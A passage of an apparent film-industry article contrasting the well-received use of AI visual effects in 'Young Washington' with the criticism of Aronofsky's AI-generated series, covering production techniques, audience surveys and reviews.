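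In one of Erwin's scenes, Washington and a companion nearly drown in an icy river. The crew built a 50-foot pool in Ireland, put the actors and a raft in water that wasn't cold, added artificial ice and filmed the close-ups. AI then extended the pool into a wide river. The close-ups show the actors' real faces, and the AI-generated parts are water and distant scenery, where few people would spot an error. Erwin also used AI to show rented cannon firing and to turn two employees in street clothes into British soldiers on horseback.

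Viewers also seem to find this kind of use more acceptable in principle. Duke University describes a survey in which most respondents accepted AI for visual effects and for dubbing films into other languages. But more of them agreed than disagreed that films using AI should be ineligible for major awards. Erwin said some critics of his film had mistaken conventional effects for AI, which suggests that they were looking for something to dislike once they had heard the film used AI, although it could also mean that the conventional effects weren't very good.

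A simpler explanation is that "Young Washington" is better. *Young Washington George Washington American History Movie Review*, on RogerEbert.com, calls it good, though "not a knockout by any means". Critics overall were lukewarm, with 63% favourable reviews on Rotten Tomatoes, but Aronofsky's series has received no comparable praise. Erwin had two hours to develop a character and a cast that included Ben Kingsley and Andy Serkis, while Aronofsky's episodes last four or five minutes each and use AI-generated faces.

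The two audiences also differed. Angel makes films for conservative and Christian viewers, who had no particular reason to feel betrayed by Erwin because he had been open about using AI in earlier work. Aronofsky's admirers expected him to defend a kind of filmmaking that AI seemed to threaten. This difference probably explains much of the anger at him, but not the complaints about lips and skin, since anyone could see those flaws.

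The real actors probably made the biggest difference, because they avoided the fault that reviewers of the series mentioned most. Erwin advises doing everything possible for real and using AI to extend it. Primordial Soup would have needed a cinema budget to do that on Erwin's scale, but it didn't need horses or a pool in Ireland to give Washington a real actor's face. It could have filmed one actor in a blue coat and generated the hill behind him, much as it had combined live actors with generated pictures in "Ancestra".
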